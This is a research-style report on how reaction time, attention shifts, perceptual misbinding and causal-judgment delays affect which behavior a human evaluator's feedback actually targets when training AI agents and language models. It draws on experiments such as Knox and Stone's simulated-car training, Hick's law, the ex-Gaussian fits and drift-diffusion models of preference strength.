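# What a human evaluator is reacting to: timing, attention and credit assignment in feedback for AI

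## How feedback is matched to behavior

Many AI systems learn partly from human judgments. Someone watches a robot or a game-playing program and presses "good" or "bad", or reads a chatbot's answer and rates it, and a training method uses the judgment to change the system's behavior. The method must determine which part of the behavior the judgment was about. In this report, the person who judges is the evaluator (much of the literature says trainer or annotator), and the recorded judgment is the feedback signal. The target is the behavior that the evaluator meant to judge or was actually reacting to.

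Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had nineteen people train a simulated car. The car starts between two steep hills and has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to reach the top of one. It takes a new action about every 150 milliseconds. The evaluators watched on a screen and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval.

Suppose the car reverses its thrust too early while backing up the left slope to get a run-up. The evaluator presses "bad" 600 milliseconds later. By then the car has started four more actions and may be driving well again. A program that applied the press to the current action would penalize the recovery. Knox and Stone's algorithm, TAMER, spread the penalty over the actions the car had taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before the press. At this pace, that window covers three or four actions, though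 the evaluator may have meant only one.

The same researchers also had people train a program to play Tetris, where each action places a piece. Actions came less than once a second, so the evaluators could easily respond to individual ones. Knox and Stone's rule of thumb is that a person can label a particular action when each time step (the interval in which the agent takes one action) lasts several seconds, but not when there are several time steps per second. They had not studied where the threshold lies between the two.

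### Where the delay comes from

The feedback delay runs from the target behavior to the moment the computer logs the signal. In between, the evaluator has to notice the event, judge it, choose a response and move a hand, and the device has to register the movement. Green's *Driver Reaction Time* divides braking into similar steps. The driver senses a shape in the road, recognizes a person, works out that the car is going to hit them, and decides whether to brake or steer. Then the foot moves and the brakes engage. The third step involves looking ahead, as does much of evaluation. The early reversal, for example, is a mistake only because it will leave the car short of the hilltop.

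Expectation changes these times a lot. Green estimates that a driver who expects to brake takes about 0.7 seconds to do so, while one surprised by a car or pedestrian from the side takes about 1.5 seconds. Green also warns that no standard reaction time exists or could exist.

Psychologists have been dividing reaction times into the times of separate mental steps since 1868. Posner (2005) recounts in *Timing the Brain* that Franciscus Donders timed people giving one response to one unvarying stimulus, then timed them when they had to tell two stimuli apart. He subtracted the first time from the second to get the time needed to tell the stimuli apart. This method assumes that mental steps run strictly one after another, but Posner cautions that many activities involve parallel processing and feedback loops.

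Recordings of brain activity support the caution. In *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram* (Weindel, Borst and van Maanen, 2025), 26 people pressed a key to indicate which of two striped patches had the higher contrast, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. A statistical model identified five events that recurred in each trial. The first three, which the researchers read as two steps of visual encoding and one of orienting attention, were over about 200 milliseconds after the patches appeared. The longest interval, from orienting attention to the start of the hand movement, took about 260 milliseconds when the instructions stressed speed and roughly 175 more when they stressed accuracy. The movement command began about 100 milliseconds before the key press, and the signal that the researchers associate with the decision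 peaked after that, just before the press. So people were still deciding when the hand movement was already under way. The judgment lengthened the most, even in a task with the same simple question on every trial.

Equipment also adds error to measured response times. In *Mental chronometry in the pocket?*, Pronk, Wiers and colleagues (2019) used a mechanical finger to respond to stimuli after known intervals on ten combinations of device and browser. The browsers overestimated the response time by 58 to 133 milliseconds on average. On the same MacBook, the average overestimate was 78 milliseconds in Firefox and 133 in Safari. An error of 133 milliseconds is most of the duration of one action in the simulated car task.

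Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, review methods that read approval or disapproval from brain signals, so the person doesn't have to press a key. When a person sees an error, the brain's electrical response has a negative peak between 80 and 300 milliseconds afterwards and a positive peak between 200 and 500. The later peak can still come three of the car's actions after the error.

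An ordinary training log records only the total delay between a behavior and the feedback on it. *What is prepared in temporal preparation?*, a review of how people ready themselves for an expected event, notes that a response time is the sum of several stages, so a change in the total does not by itself show which stage changed. If an evaluator is only slow to move their hand, their judgment is unaffected, but if they notice the behavior late, they may end up judging something else.

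### Latency, misbinding and attention

Latency is the simplest reason feedback fails to match the behavior it was meant for. The evaluator judges the right event, but the signal arrives late, as in the car example. If the delay were constant, an algorithm could shift every signal back by the same amount. Because the delay varies, some algorithms use a delay distribution, which gives a probability to each possible delay.

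Temporal misbinding is a perceptual error in which a feature of one moment seems to belong to an earlier or later one. In *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain*, Zivony and Eimer (2024) showed people colored letters and digits in one spot, ten a second, and asked for the color and identity of the character that appeared inside a circle. People often reported the right character with the color of the one just before or after it. They answered at the end of each trial, with no time limit. *Measuring individual differences in the speed of attention* notes that the lack of time pressure in such tasks largely removes the effect of response speed from the results. Correcting for response delay would therefore not fix these errors. An evaluator who misbound the car's thrust and position might sincerely criticize it for reversing on the slope when it actually reversed at the top.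 However, a car moving smoothly across a screen is much less demanding to watch than ten unrelated characters a second.

An attention shift, or a change in what the evaluator is attending to, determines what they notice and when. Zivony and Eimer (2023), in *The temporal dynamics of selective attention are reflected by distractor intrusions*, asked people to name a digit marked by a shape cue, either in a single stream of characters or in one of two streams, without telling them in advance which of the two it would be. With two streams, attention arrived later and people more often named an item that came after the cue, whereas with one stream they more often named an item from before it. Someone training the car may likewise be watching how high it climbs, miss the early reversal, and notice the trouble only once the car has visibly lost height. They then press promptly and honestly, but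 in response to the later event. Attention also affects what people notice in a finished text, even though they can read it at their own pace. Someone checking the arithmetic in an answer can overlook an insulting sentence.

The two effects are related, since Zivony and Eimer explain misbinding largely by variation in when attention engages. But the effects produce different errors in the data. Misbinding combines parts of different moments into an event that never happened, while a shift of attention can make the evaluator see the wrong event accurately.

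### Reinforcement learning and its own credit problem

Most methods that use such signals belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) set out the standard terms in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment. At each time step it is in some state (for the car, a position and a speed) and takes an action (a push one way or the other). The environment may then return a number called a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions in each state is its policy, and one run from start to finish is an episode. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the model itself.

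Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later keeps about 37% of its value. For the car, a hundred steps last fifteen seconds, far longer than the fraction of a second an evaluator takes to press a key.

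The environment gives the simulated car a score of −1 for every time step until it reaches the goal, so the total shows how long the car took but not which pushes helped. Credit assignment means deciding which earlier actions a signal should count for or against. Pignatelli and colleagues explain that this is hard because an outcome often follows from a few isolated decisions made much earlier. In their small illustrative example, the first action alone determines whether a reward comes at the end.

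Knox and Stone argued that an attentive human evaluator removes this problem. A person can foresee where an action leads and respond to it within a moment, so the algorithm needs to search only a short window. But it must still find the action the evaluator had in mind, which depends on what that person saw and thought. In ordinary credit assignment, the agent looks for the action that caused the reward, and it can get closer to the answer by trying the same situation again and acting differently. More practice does not necessarily help match feedback to behavior, because if feedback always arrives two actions late, more of it reinforces the same mistake.

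The argument depends on evaluators being "attentive" and judging one moment at a time. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a person's feedback may refer to one state or to a whole sequence of them. If an evaluator waits for the car to reach the top before pressing "good", the algorithm still has to solve most of the original problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit.

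### Who decides what a signal refers to

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and provides a useful way to compare kinds of feedback. In its scheme, a "translation algorithm" turns a raw measurement, such as a key press or a slider position, into a target and a value. The target can be as small as a single action in a single state or as large as a set of episodes. Metz, Lindner and colleagues write that, for buttons and sliders, most work in machine learning treats the translation as trivial and uses the reading as it stands. They also separate feedback that a system requests from feedback that people volunteer. The target is known when the system has presented a behavior and requested feedback on it, but the system may have to infer the target of volunteered feedback because the evaluator picked it.

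| Format | What the evaluator does | Who decides what the signal refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Live signals to an acting agent | Presses a key or speaks while the agent acts | The evaluator picks the moment; the algorithm picks the actions |
| Continuous ratings during playback | Moves a slider or dial while a recording runs | The algorithm, through the lag it assumes between recording and slider |
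| Interventions | Takes control away from the agent | The evaluator picks when to step in; the algorithm picks which earlier actions to blame |
| Span and step labels | Marks a stretch of text or a step of reasoning | The evaluator, within the units that the interface offers |
| One rating or comparison of a whole output | Scores a finished answer or picks the better of two | The system picks what to show; the algorithm divides the verdict among the parts |

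When feedback is given live, silence also has to be interpreted. Metz and colleagues suggest that a system can sometimes treat it as agreement. Knox and Stone's program ignored it because the evaluator might have stopped paying attention or might have left satisfied. A slider always gives a reading, but a slider that hasn't moved is ambiguous for the same reason.

When an expert takes over from an agent, each corrective action is recorded with the state in which the expert took it, but it is less clear what the agent did wrong before the takeover. *RLIF* (2023) treats the decision to intervene as a reward signal, which lets the agent learn even from people whose corrections are poor. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) addresses experts who step in late. An earlier method assumed that the states in a small window just before a takeover were bad. Late takeovers require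 a much larger window, which is likely to include harmless actions, so the 2026 method tries to infer which actions led the expert to step in. Someone has to supply it with some information about how late each intervention was.

Span labels leave the least guesswork about which behavior the feedback refers to, because evaluators mark the passage they are judging and can take as long as they need to read, though they still mark only what they notice.

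Judgments of whole outputs are at the other extreme, and they dominate the training of language models. Metz and colleagues remark that comparisons of two outputs have become so common that many people take "human feedback" to mean nothing else. One advantage of a comparison is that it gives the evaluator a reference point. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a single rating lacks one, so the evaluator must stay consistent without help. But a comparison also makes it harder to tell what the evaluator reacted to, because the reason could lie in either output. An evaluator may prefer the first answer because of one good paragraph in it or one false sentence in the second, and the recorded choice is the same.

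## Reaction-time experiments: how long a judgment takes

An algorithm that learns from key presses needs an estimate of how late the presses come. Knox and Stone took theirs from laboratory psychology, where experimenters know exactly when a stimulus appeared and can measure the delay before the response.

In the simplest experiment, a person presses a single key as soon as a light comes on, with nothing to decide. Young adults typically take about 0.2 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that no evaluator responds in under 0.2 seconds.

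Choosing among several responses takes longer. In the early 1950s the British psychologist William Edmund Hick sat people in front of up to ten lamps, each with its own key, and timed how long they took to press the key for whichever lamp lit up. The time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. This relation became known as Hick's law, or the Hick–Hyman law, after Hick and the American psychologist Ray Hyman:

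T = b · log₂(n + 1)

T is the decision time, n is the number of equally likely alternatives, and b is a constant that experimenters fit to the person and the task. The added 1 accounts for the option of not responding. An evaluator with a "good" key and a "bad" key has n = 2, and one with a five-point scale has n = 5. Switching from two keys to five doubles n + 1 from 3 to 6, which adds exactly b to the decision time. If b were 0.15 seconds (an illustrative value), the finer scale would delay each press by one action of the simulated car. An algorithm could easily subtract that delay because the number of keys stays the same throughout a session, whereas the difficulty of the judgment varies.

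### Searching a screen and searching memory

Watching an agent for mistakes is a kind of search, a task psychologists have often timed. In *The effect of mood state on visual search times*, 33 people looked for a target among 10, 20 or 30 distractors on a smartphone. Each extra distractor added 8.8 milliseconds to the search when the target stood out at a glance and 57.3 milliseconds when people had to hunt for it. Going from 10 distractors to 30 therefore added less than 0.2 seconds to the easy search and more than 1.1 seconds to the hard one.

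Evaluators also have to remember what counts as a mistake. Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed eight students a series of one to six digits, one at a time. A warning signal came two seconds after the last digit, followed by a test digit. The students pulled one lever if the test digit was in the series and another if it wasn't. Their average response time was about 397 milliseconds plus 38 milliseconds for each digit in memory. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorized ones in turn, at 25 to 30 a second. The times for "yes" and "no" rose at about the same rate, which suggested that people scan the whole list even after finding a match.

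In a second experiment, people kept the same set of digits for a whole block of trials, and each additional digit still added 38 milliseconds to their response time. Practice with a fixed list had not made them any faster at scanning it. If the same holds for a list of faults, each additional fault still slows down an evaluator who has used the list all morning.

Response time doesn't rise linearly with the length of every kind of list, though. In hybrid search, people hold several targets in mind and look for any of them on a screen, which is closer to what an evaluator with several criteria does. *Investigating the effects of context, visual working memory, and inhibitory control* reports that response time rose linearly with the number of items on the screen but only logarithmically with the number in memory. On that pattern, adding a criterion to an already long list adds little time,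 while each new item on the screen adds as much time as the one before.

### The slow tail

All of these figures are averages, and an average describes response times poorly. *Moving Beyond the Mean in Studies of Mental Chronometry* points out that response times are almost always positively skewed: most fall near the fast end, and a long tail of slow ones stretches out behind. Psychologists often describe this shape with the ex-Gaussian distribution, which treats each response time as a sum of two random parts:

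T = X + Y

X follows a normal distribution with mean μ (mu) and standard deviation σ (sigma), and Y follows an exponential distribution with mean τ (tau). The average response time is μ + τ and the variance is σ² + τ². Raising μ moves the whole distribution later, while raising τ mostly lengthens the tail.

If μ = 0.5 seconds, σ = 0.05 and τ = 0.3, the average response time is 0.8 seconds. Half of the responses arrive within about 0.71 seconds, but 37% take longer than 0.8 and 5% take longer than 1.4. A harder task might raise the average to 0.9 seconds. If the increase is all in μ, the slowest 5% begin at 1.5 seconds, and an algorithm can correct for the change by matching each response to a moment a tenth of a second earlier. If it is all in τ, the slowest 5% begin at 1.7 seconds while the fastest responses hardly change, so no single shift can correct for it.

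Hockley (1984) found both patterns in *Analysis of Response Time Distributions in the Study of Cognitive Processes*. Hockley timed people on a visual search and a memory search, varied the number of items in the set, and fitted the ex-Gaussian to the times. Knox and Stone cite this study for human response times and reprint histograms from it. The histograms show the times of one subject's correct "no" answers for sets of three, four and five items, on an axis from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds.

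Larger sets slowed people down in both tasks. In visual search, most of the increase was in μ, so the fastest responses came later and the others moved with them. In memory search, μ rose somewhat, τ rose much more and σ changed little, so the fastest responses stayed about where they were while the tail grew. Hockley reasoned that if people check items one by one at a steady pace, each extra item should add a similar amount of time to every response, which would mainly raise μ. The visual search results fitted this account but the memory search results did not, which is a problem for Sternberg's theory that people scan memory one item at a time.

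Palmer, Horowitz and colleagues (2011), in *What Are the Shapes of Response Time Distributions in Visual Search?*, later collected far more data on visual search. Their 28 observers searched displays of 3 to 18 items, with about 500 trials per person for each combination of display size and correct answer. The easiest task was to find a red bar among green ones. A harder one was to find a red vertical bar among green vertical and red horizontal bars, and the hardest was to find a 2 among 5s. Display size did not affect the distributions in the easiest task. In the other two it affected τ as well as μ, so Hockley's finding that τ stays constant in visual search did not replicate.

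The histograms from the hardest task suggest one reason for the disagreement. As the display grew, the response times for both "yes" and "no" answers spread out, but only the "no" distribution started later. The Hockley plots that Knox and Stone reprinted were of "no" answers.

Evaluators may also take longer to approve than to disapprove. Someone checking for faults can press "bad" as soon as they find one, but can press "good" only after looking long enough to be satisfied that there are none. If evaluation works like these searches, using a single delay distribution for both keys would match either approvals or disapprovals to the wrong moments.

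The ex-Gaussian is best taken as a description of the shape of the delay distribution, because psychologists have disagreed about whether μ or τ would be the duration of the decision. Palmer and colleagues cite one theorist who assigned the decision to the normal part and another who assigned it to the exponential part.

### Why harder judgments take longer

Evidence-accumulation models offer an explanation for the shape. Ratcliff, in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (1978), proposed that people compare a test item with all the memorized items in parallel, and that each comparison is a random walk, in which a running total of evidence drifts toward "match" or "no match" while noise pushes it back and forth. People answer "yes" as soon as one comparison ends in a match, but "no" only after every comparison has ended without one.

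The drift-diffusion model, which grew out of this work, applies the same idea to any choice between two responses. A single running total of evidence moves between two boundaries, and the person responds when it reaches either one. The drift rate is the average speed at which evidence builds up. The distance between the boundaries represents caution, since a wider gap means the person waits for more evidence. Reaction time also includes the time needed to see the stimulus and move the hand.

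When the evidence is clear, the total moves almost straight to one boundary. With weak evidence it moves back and forth, so some decisions still finish quickly by chance but others take a very long time. Weak evidence therefore lengthens the slow tail of the response-time distribution more than it delays the fastest responses.

Palmer and colleagues also fitted a model of this family, with a single boundary, to their search data. The estimated drift rate fell as the task became harder and as the display grew. People accepted the least evidence in the hardest task, the search for a 2 among 5s, but were still slowest there, so extra caution can't explain their slowness. Caution does slow people down when experimenters ask for it, as in the contrast experiment by Weindel and colleagues.

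### Subtle faults and late blame

The feedback delay therefore depends on what the evaluator is judging. An evaluator will press "bad" quickly when a robot drops a cup and more slowly when it grips the cup slightly too hard.

*Influences of dynamic and static retrieval cues on memory for events* gives an idea of how much subtlety can matter with more lifelike material. People saw images or videos of someone doing something and judged whether they had seen that event before. Some of the new events paired a familiar actor with a familiar action that a different actor had performed. When people correctly rejected these, τ was 0.207 seconds longer than when they recognized an old event. When the action was new, and so easier to reject, τ was only 0.028 seconds longer. The subtle mismatch lengthened the tail about seven times as much, even though the answer was "no" both times.

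Suppose an evaluator reacts to obvious faults after 0.5 seconds and to subtle ones after 1 second, but an algorithm assumes 0.75 seconds for both. The algorithm would then assign the blame for an obvious fault to what happened a quarter of a second before it, and the blame for a subtle fault to what happened a quarter of a second after it, perhaps during the recovery. The simulated car takes nearly two actions in that time.

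These errors won't even out over many presses, because the error for each kind of fault is in the same direction every time. They would tend to even out if the delays varied at random. A wider window would be more likely to include the right action but, as with late takeovers, would also include more harmless ones.

The problem may get worse as training goes on, because the mistakes that remain are likely to be subtler than an untrained agent's glaring ones and so take longer to judge. A delay estimated from the first ten minutes would then be too short for the last ten, unless the evaluator speeds up enough with practice to compensate.

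### What button-press experiments leave out

Sternberg listed several features of the digit experiments that might limit how far the results generalize. One was that people could not see the next stimulus until they had responded to the last. But an evaluator watching a live agent keeps seeing new behavior while still judging the old.

The delays measured in laboratories also come from unusually careful people. Sternberg rewarded speed and accuracy, dropped participants who made too many errors, and left the remaining wrong answers out of the analysis. Palmer and colleagues used experienced observers and had them take frequent breaks. A tired evaluator in the second hour of a session may respond more slowly and with more variable delays.

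A more basic difference is that the experimenter decides what the stimulus is and when it begins. When someone evaluates the car, it becomes clear only gradually that the car reversed too early and has too little speed for the far hill, so there may be no single moment from which to measure the delay.

The evaluator may also choose to wait. A person who sees the car reverse early can hold off pressing "bad" to see whether it still makes it up the hill. How long they wait depends on how soon it becomes clear whether the car will recover, so measuring their reflexes wouldn't predict it. Knox and Stone similarly wrote that their method might need changes for tasks where the evaluator can't judge behavior within a short window, for example because its results come later.

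Some evaluators will never press, whereas someone who finds nothing in a search experiment has to answer "no" before the next trial. *Visual search habits and the spatial structure of scenes* reports that people gave up on hard displays after about 6 seconds, compared with the 2 seconds they needed to search easy ones. The simulated car takes forty actions in 6 seconds. Another possible reason for silence is that an evaluator senses something is wrong, can't find it in that time, and lets it go.

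Language adds its own delay, because a sentence takes time to say and its meaning may not be clear until well after it starts. Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025), in *Timing the Message*, accounted for this delay in an assistant that gives spoken warnings to drivers and pilots in simulations. They allowed about 0.3 seconds per word and distinguished the point when a listener has heard enough to act from the reaction delay that follows. In their example, "Shift right, car merging from the left side", the listener can act after the second word.

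The same separation would help with feedback on a talking agent. If a sentence first becomes objectionable at its twelfth word, the evaluator has nothing to react to for about 3.6 seconds, and the ordinary reaction time begins after that. An algorithm that measured the delay from the start of the sentence would wrongly count those 3.6 seconds as part of the evaluator's reaction time. Hsu and colleagues found that accounting for the delays raised success rates by over 40%, but they tested the assistant on simulated people. They used a language model to estimate how much a listener understands after each word, and they have not yet checked those estimates against real listeners.

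All of this tends to make real feedback slower and more variable than laboratory key presses, which helps explain why people who rate a recording continuously can lag several seconds behind it.

### Response time as a sign of preference strength

Since 2024, a group of papers has used response time to estimate how strongly a person preferred the option they chose. These papers deal with comparisons, where the system doesn't need to search back for what the person was reacting to.

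The drift-diffusion model supplies the link. In the version used in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the drift rate v is the difference between what the two answers are worth to the person, and the boundaries are at +½ and −½. The standard results for this model give the probability of choosing the better answer and the average decision time, in the model's own units:

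P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ)

E[t] = tanh(v/2) / (2v)

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning comparisons into scores when training language models. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that drift-diffusion reduces to Bradley–Terry when response time is ignored. The second formula is what the usual method leaves out. Some values show what it adds:

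| Difference in worth (v) | Chooses the better answer | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.12 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.06 |

As v rises from 4 to 8, the choices hardly change, so it would take a great many choices to tell the two cases apart, but the decision time falls by almost half. If each choice counts as +½ or −½, the average choice divided by the average time is exactly v.

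*ResponseRank* (2025) explains that v is useful in addition to the ranking because the sizes of the gaps carry information about what people value that the ranking lacks. This information can improve predictions about choices outside the original data and reduce the number of labels needed. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that the method in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) learns from substantially less data than choices alone would require, though in a simpler setting where the worth of each option is a weighted sum of known features.

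Response times may help most when labelers disagree. Suppose two people mildly prefer answer A (v = −2) and a third strongly prefers B (v = 8). About 59% of their choices will favor A, though their average preference, 4/3, favors B. Anonymous pooled choices can't show the average preference, because a labeler chooses B almost every time whether v is 4 or 8. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses response times to estimate the average, but not by simply dividing the pooled choices by the pooled times. In this example, that would give about −0.6, which still favors A, because the two hesitant people account for most of the total time.

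*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* reaches a similar conclusion about models that try to infer a new person's values from a few examples in the prompt. It proves that the person's choices alone aren't always enough to do this, and that adding response times solves this problem.

These results assume that the recorded time is mostly decision time, but a labeler comparing two long chatbot answers spends most of that time reading. Two 200-word answers take well over a minute to read at ordinary speeds, so a difference in length can easily affect the recorded time more than a difference in preference does. A quick choice may also come from a labeler who skimmed. *Preference Learning with Response Time* uses a training objective designed to keep small errors in the response-time model from biasing the learned scores. This offers some protection, but leaving out a minute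 of reading would not be a small error.

Even a perfect estimate of preference strength would not show what the person was reacting to. Someone who rejects an answer within seconds may have a strong overall preference, or may have stopped reading at one offensive sentence near the top.

The two ways of using response time also give different explanations for the same delay. If a live evaluator presses "bad" unusually late, an algorithm that models only the delay will place the target further back in time, while one that models only preference strength will treat the fault as minor. Both can be right, since minor faults take longer to judge. A method that used both ideas would have to use one key press to estimate both what the evaluator saw and how clearly they saw it.

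## Experiments on perceiving the wrong moment and blaming the wrong cause

Even with an exact measure of how long an evaluator took to respond, an algorithm could assign the feedback to the wrong behavior, because the evaluator may have misperceived when something happened or blamed one event for the effects of another. Psychologists have studied both kinds of error in people who watched streams of letters, pressed buttons that lit up triangles or held a hand in cold water. None of these participants rated AI systems, so applying the results to feedback for AI is an inference.

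### Misbinding in rapid streams

Experimenters detect timing errors of less than a second with rapid serial visual presentation, in which each item replaces the last before people have fully taken it in. Zivony and Eimer used this method to present their streams of colored characters.

Twenty people each completed 240 trials, reporting the color and identity of the circled character. Each character appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for another 50. People then chose their answer from a grid that combined four colors with four characters. Three of the colors and three of the characters came from the target and its two neighbors in the stream, while the fourth color and fourth character had not appeared.

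People got both the color and the character right on only 48.2% of trials. On another 32.9%, they combined one feature of the target with one feature of a neighbor. They rarely chose the color or the character that had not appeared (4.0% and 2.4% of trials), so guessing explains few of the errors. In most errors, people assigned features they had seen to the wrong moment.

Participants also got the character wrong more often than the color. They reported the right color with a neighboring item's character in 21.1% of trials, and the right character with a neighbor's color in 11.8%. Zivony and Eimer think this happens because people register a color sooner than they identify a character, so the next item has more chance to interfere with identifying the character. Someone evaluating a fast video game might similarly be right about a red flash on the screen but wrong about which move went with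 it.

The experiment was a response to Edward Vul and Anina Rich, who had argued that attention plays no part in binding features. They proposed that people sample a character's color and identity separately, each from around the time of the cue, and perceive the two samples as one object. If so, a person's mistake about the character would not help predict which color they report. Vul and Rich tested 14 people and found only a negligible link between mistakes about the character and the color reported.

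Zivony and Eimer found a clearer link between the two features, a character's identity and its color. People took both features from the same neighbor on 8.4% of trials and one from each neighbor on 4.3%. That difference could arise even if people sampled the features separately, because someone who tends to see everything slightly late would often take both from the later neighbor. But the researchers also compared trials within each person, scoring a reported color as −1 if it came from the character before the target, 0 if from the target and +1 if from the character after. The average score was −0.10 when people reported the earlier character, about 0 when they reported the target and 0.13 when they reported the later one. With perfect binding, the scores would have been −1, 0 and +1, so the two features tended to shift together, but only slightly.

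Some other evidence fits Vul and Rich better. Rangelov and Zeki (2014), in *Non-binding relationship between visual features*, briefly showed people single bars and tested how well they could report each bar's color and orientation. Accuracy on one was independent of accuracy on the other, even though people were attending to the bar. But each bar appeared alone, so this experiment provides little evidence about how people keep successive moments apart.

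The dispute matters for credit assignment because an algorithm can search slightly earlier or later for a single moment that the evaluator perceived, but no time shift can repair a mixture of two moments. In Zivony and Eimer's data, people mixed features from different moments in 37.2% of trials and reported a neighbor's color and character together in 8.4%. Most of the errors were therefore mixtures, even if attention does help to bind features.

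Errors at ten items a second could matter for feedback on fast games, quick robot movements or video with rapid cuts. They hardly matter for text, because a reader who is unsure of the word order can reread it.

People can also mismatch features in memory when items appear much more slowly. Schneegans, McMaster and Bays (2022), in *Role of time in binding features in visual working memory*, showed people three colored shapes in the same place, one per second. When asked for the color and shape of, say, the second item, people made color errors that were largely unrelated to their shape errors. When shown one of the shapes again and asked for its color and its place in the sequence, people who gave the wrong place often gave the color that belonged to that place. These errors closely matched a model in which people link the color and the shape separately to a place in the sequence, rather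 than directly to each other. An evaluator who watches a robot grasp three cups and comments afterwards could likewise pair the grip on the second cup with the spill from the third. They could check by replaying the recording.

### When attention engages

Zivony and Eimer explain the errors in rapid streams through attentional episodes. When a person detects something that may be relevant, their visual processing intensifies for about 150 to 250 milliseconds for everything at that location, relevant or not. If the episode starts promptly, the target benefits most and the person usually sees it correctly, but if it starts late, the next item benefits most. An episode lasts about as long as two characters in the stream, or one to two actions of the simulated car.

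An episode starts only once the person has detected something, so items after the target generally interfere more than items before it. An evaluator watching for collisions might therefore notice the impact but pair it with the steering that came just afterwards. An algorithm that subtracted the correct response delay would then penalize the steering at the moment of impact, although the evaluator had judged the steering just after it.

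People differ considerably in how quickly their attention engages. In one experiment in *Measuring individual differences in the speed of attention*, 64 students tried to name a circled digit that was immediately followed by another. On average they named the next digit instead on 29.6% of trials, but one student did so on 93.3%. These tendencies were stable, with a reliability above 0.90 over a year (1 would be perfect), and a task of about five minutes could measure them. A feedback system for fast agents could in principle test each evaluator this way before a session. The researchers did not test whether the scores predict mistakes about a moving agent.

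### Missed and reordered events

Noticing one event can also make a person miss the next, an effect called the attentional blink. In *Attention Increases the Temporal Precision of Conscious Perception*, Chennu, Craston and colleagues (2009) put two letters in a stream of digits that changed about every 106 milliseconds. The table shows how often people identified the second letter on trials where they had identified the first.

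| Position of the second letter | Time after the first letter | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Next item | 0.11 seconds | 83% |
| Third item after | 0.32 seconds | 54% |
| Eighth item after | 0.85 seconds | 74% |

The usual explanation is that people are still storing the first letter in memory a third of a second later, which disrupts their attention to anything new. The drop was larger in the study of individual differences, where people named the second of two digits 81.1% of the time when it came seven items after the first, but 40.8% when it came three items after.

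Chennu and colleagues also recorded brain activity. Even when people identified a letter during the blink, the timing of a brain response associated with storing it in memory varied more from trial to trial. This suggests that people perceive some events at less predictable times, although the response is also weaker during the blink, which could make its timing harder to measure.

The attentional blink could affect live feedback when an agent makes two mistakes in quick succession. If a robot arm knocks over a cup and scrapes the table a third of a second later, the evaluator may miss the scrape and react only to the cup. An algorithm that treated no second press as approval would then reward the scrape. If the scrape came two seconds later, the blink would be over and would not cause the evaluator to miss it.

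Attention can also change the order in which events seem to happen, because people tend to perceive an event they are attending to as earlier than one they are not. Psychologists call this prior entry. *Attention and the Speed of Information Processing* describes the usual test. Experimenters present a flash and a click at varying short intervals and direct people's attention to one of them. People then say which came first or whether the two were simultaneous. If people attending to the flash judge the two simultaneous when the click actually came 40 milliseconds earlier (an illustrative figure), the prior-entry effect is 40 milliseconds.

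A test like this measures only the difference in perceived timing between the two events, so it cannot show whether attention speeds up perception of one or inattention slows down perception of the other. *Attention and the Speed of Information Processing* argues for the slowing, which it calls posterior entry. Either way, an evaluator watching a robot's gripper might see it open before the cup slips, when the cup slipped first, and blame the gripper for a fall it was responding to. An effect of 40 milliseconds could reverse the apparent order only of events that almost coincide, and it is about a quarter of the length of one action in the car task.

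Attention can also affect how long something seems to be present. Ishaq and Goddard (2026), in *Attention biases the appearance of rapidly alternating stimuli*, showed 28 people a display that alternated between two colored frames 7.5 times a second. Each frame was on half the time, but one contained the silhouette of an object. People judged the display as if that frame's color had been on 55.8% of the time. The effect was weaker when neither frame stood out and only the instructions directed attention to one of them. If something similar happens when a robot jitters between two movements, an evaluator might overestimate how long it spends on the more conspicuous one.

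### Delay and causal judgment

Pausing or replaying a recording can correct many of these errors, but it helps less when an evaluator saw all the events correctly and misjudged what caused them.

In the classic experiment on delay (Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson, 1989), people pressed a key that had a 75% chance of lighting up a triangle on a screen, and the experimenters varied how long the triangle took to light up. People rated the key as less effective as the delay grew. *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning* (Greville and Buehner, 2012) reports that at delays of four seconds or more, participants could not tell a working key from one that made no difference.

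Greville and Buehner ran a similar task with 91 students. The triangle lit up after 50% or 75% of presses, with a delay of 0, 2 or 5 seconds, and also lit up by itself once in every ten seconds. Ratings again fell as the delay increased. The simulated car takes more than thirty actions in five seconds, so an evaluator who sees it fail to reach the hilltop could blame many later actions instead of the early reversal.

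People may also give the credit to another action. In a 1987 experiment, Shanks and Dickinson had people alternate between two equally effective keys, one that lit the triangle immediately and one that took four seconds. People gave the slow key low ratings. They overrated the fast key's effect, and rated it higher than equally effective keys when both worked immediately. In *Causal Induction from Continuous Event Streams*, Buehner and May (2009) suggest that people credited the fast key with some of the flashes that the slow key had caused. This explanation is a guess, because Shanks and Dickinson didn't report when people pressed each key. An evaluator would make the same kind of mistake by blaming an agent's latest action for the result of an earlier one.

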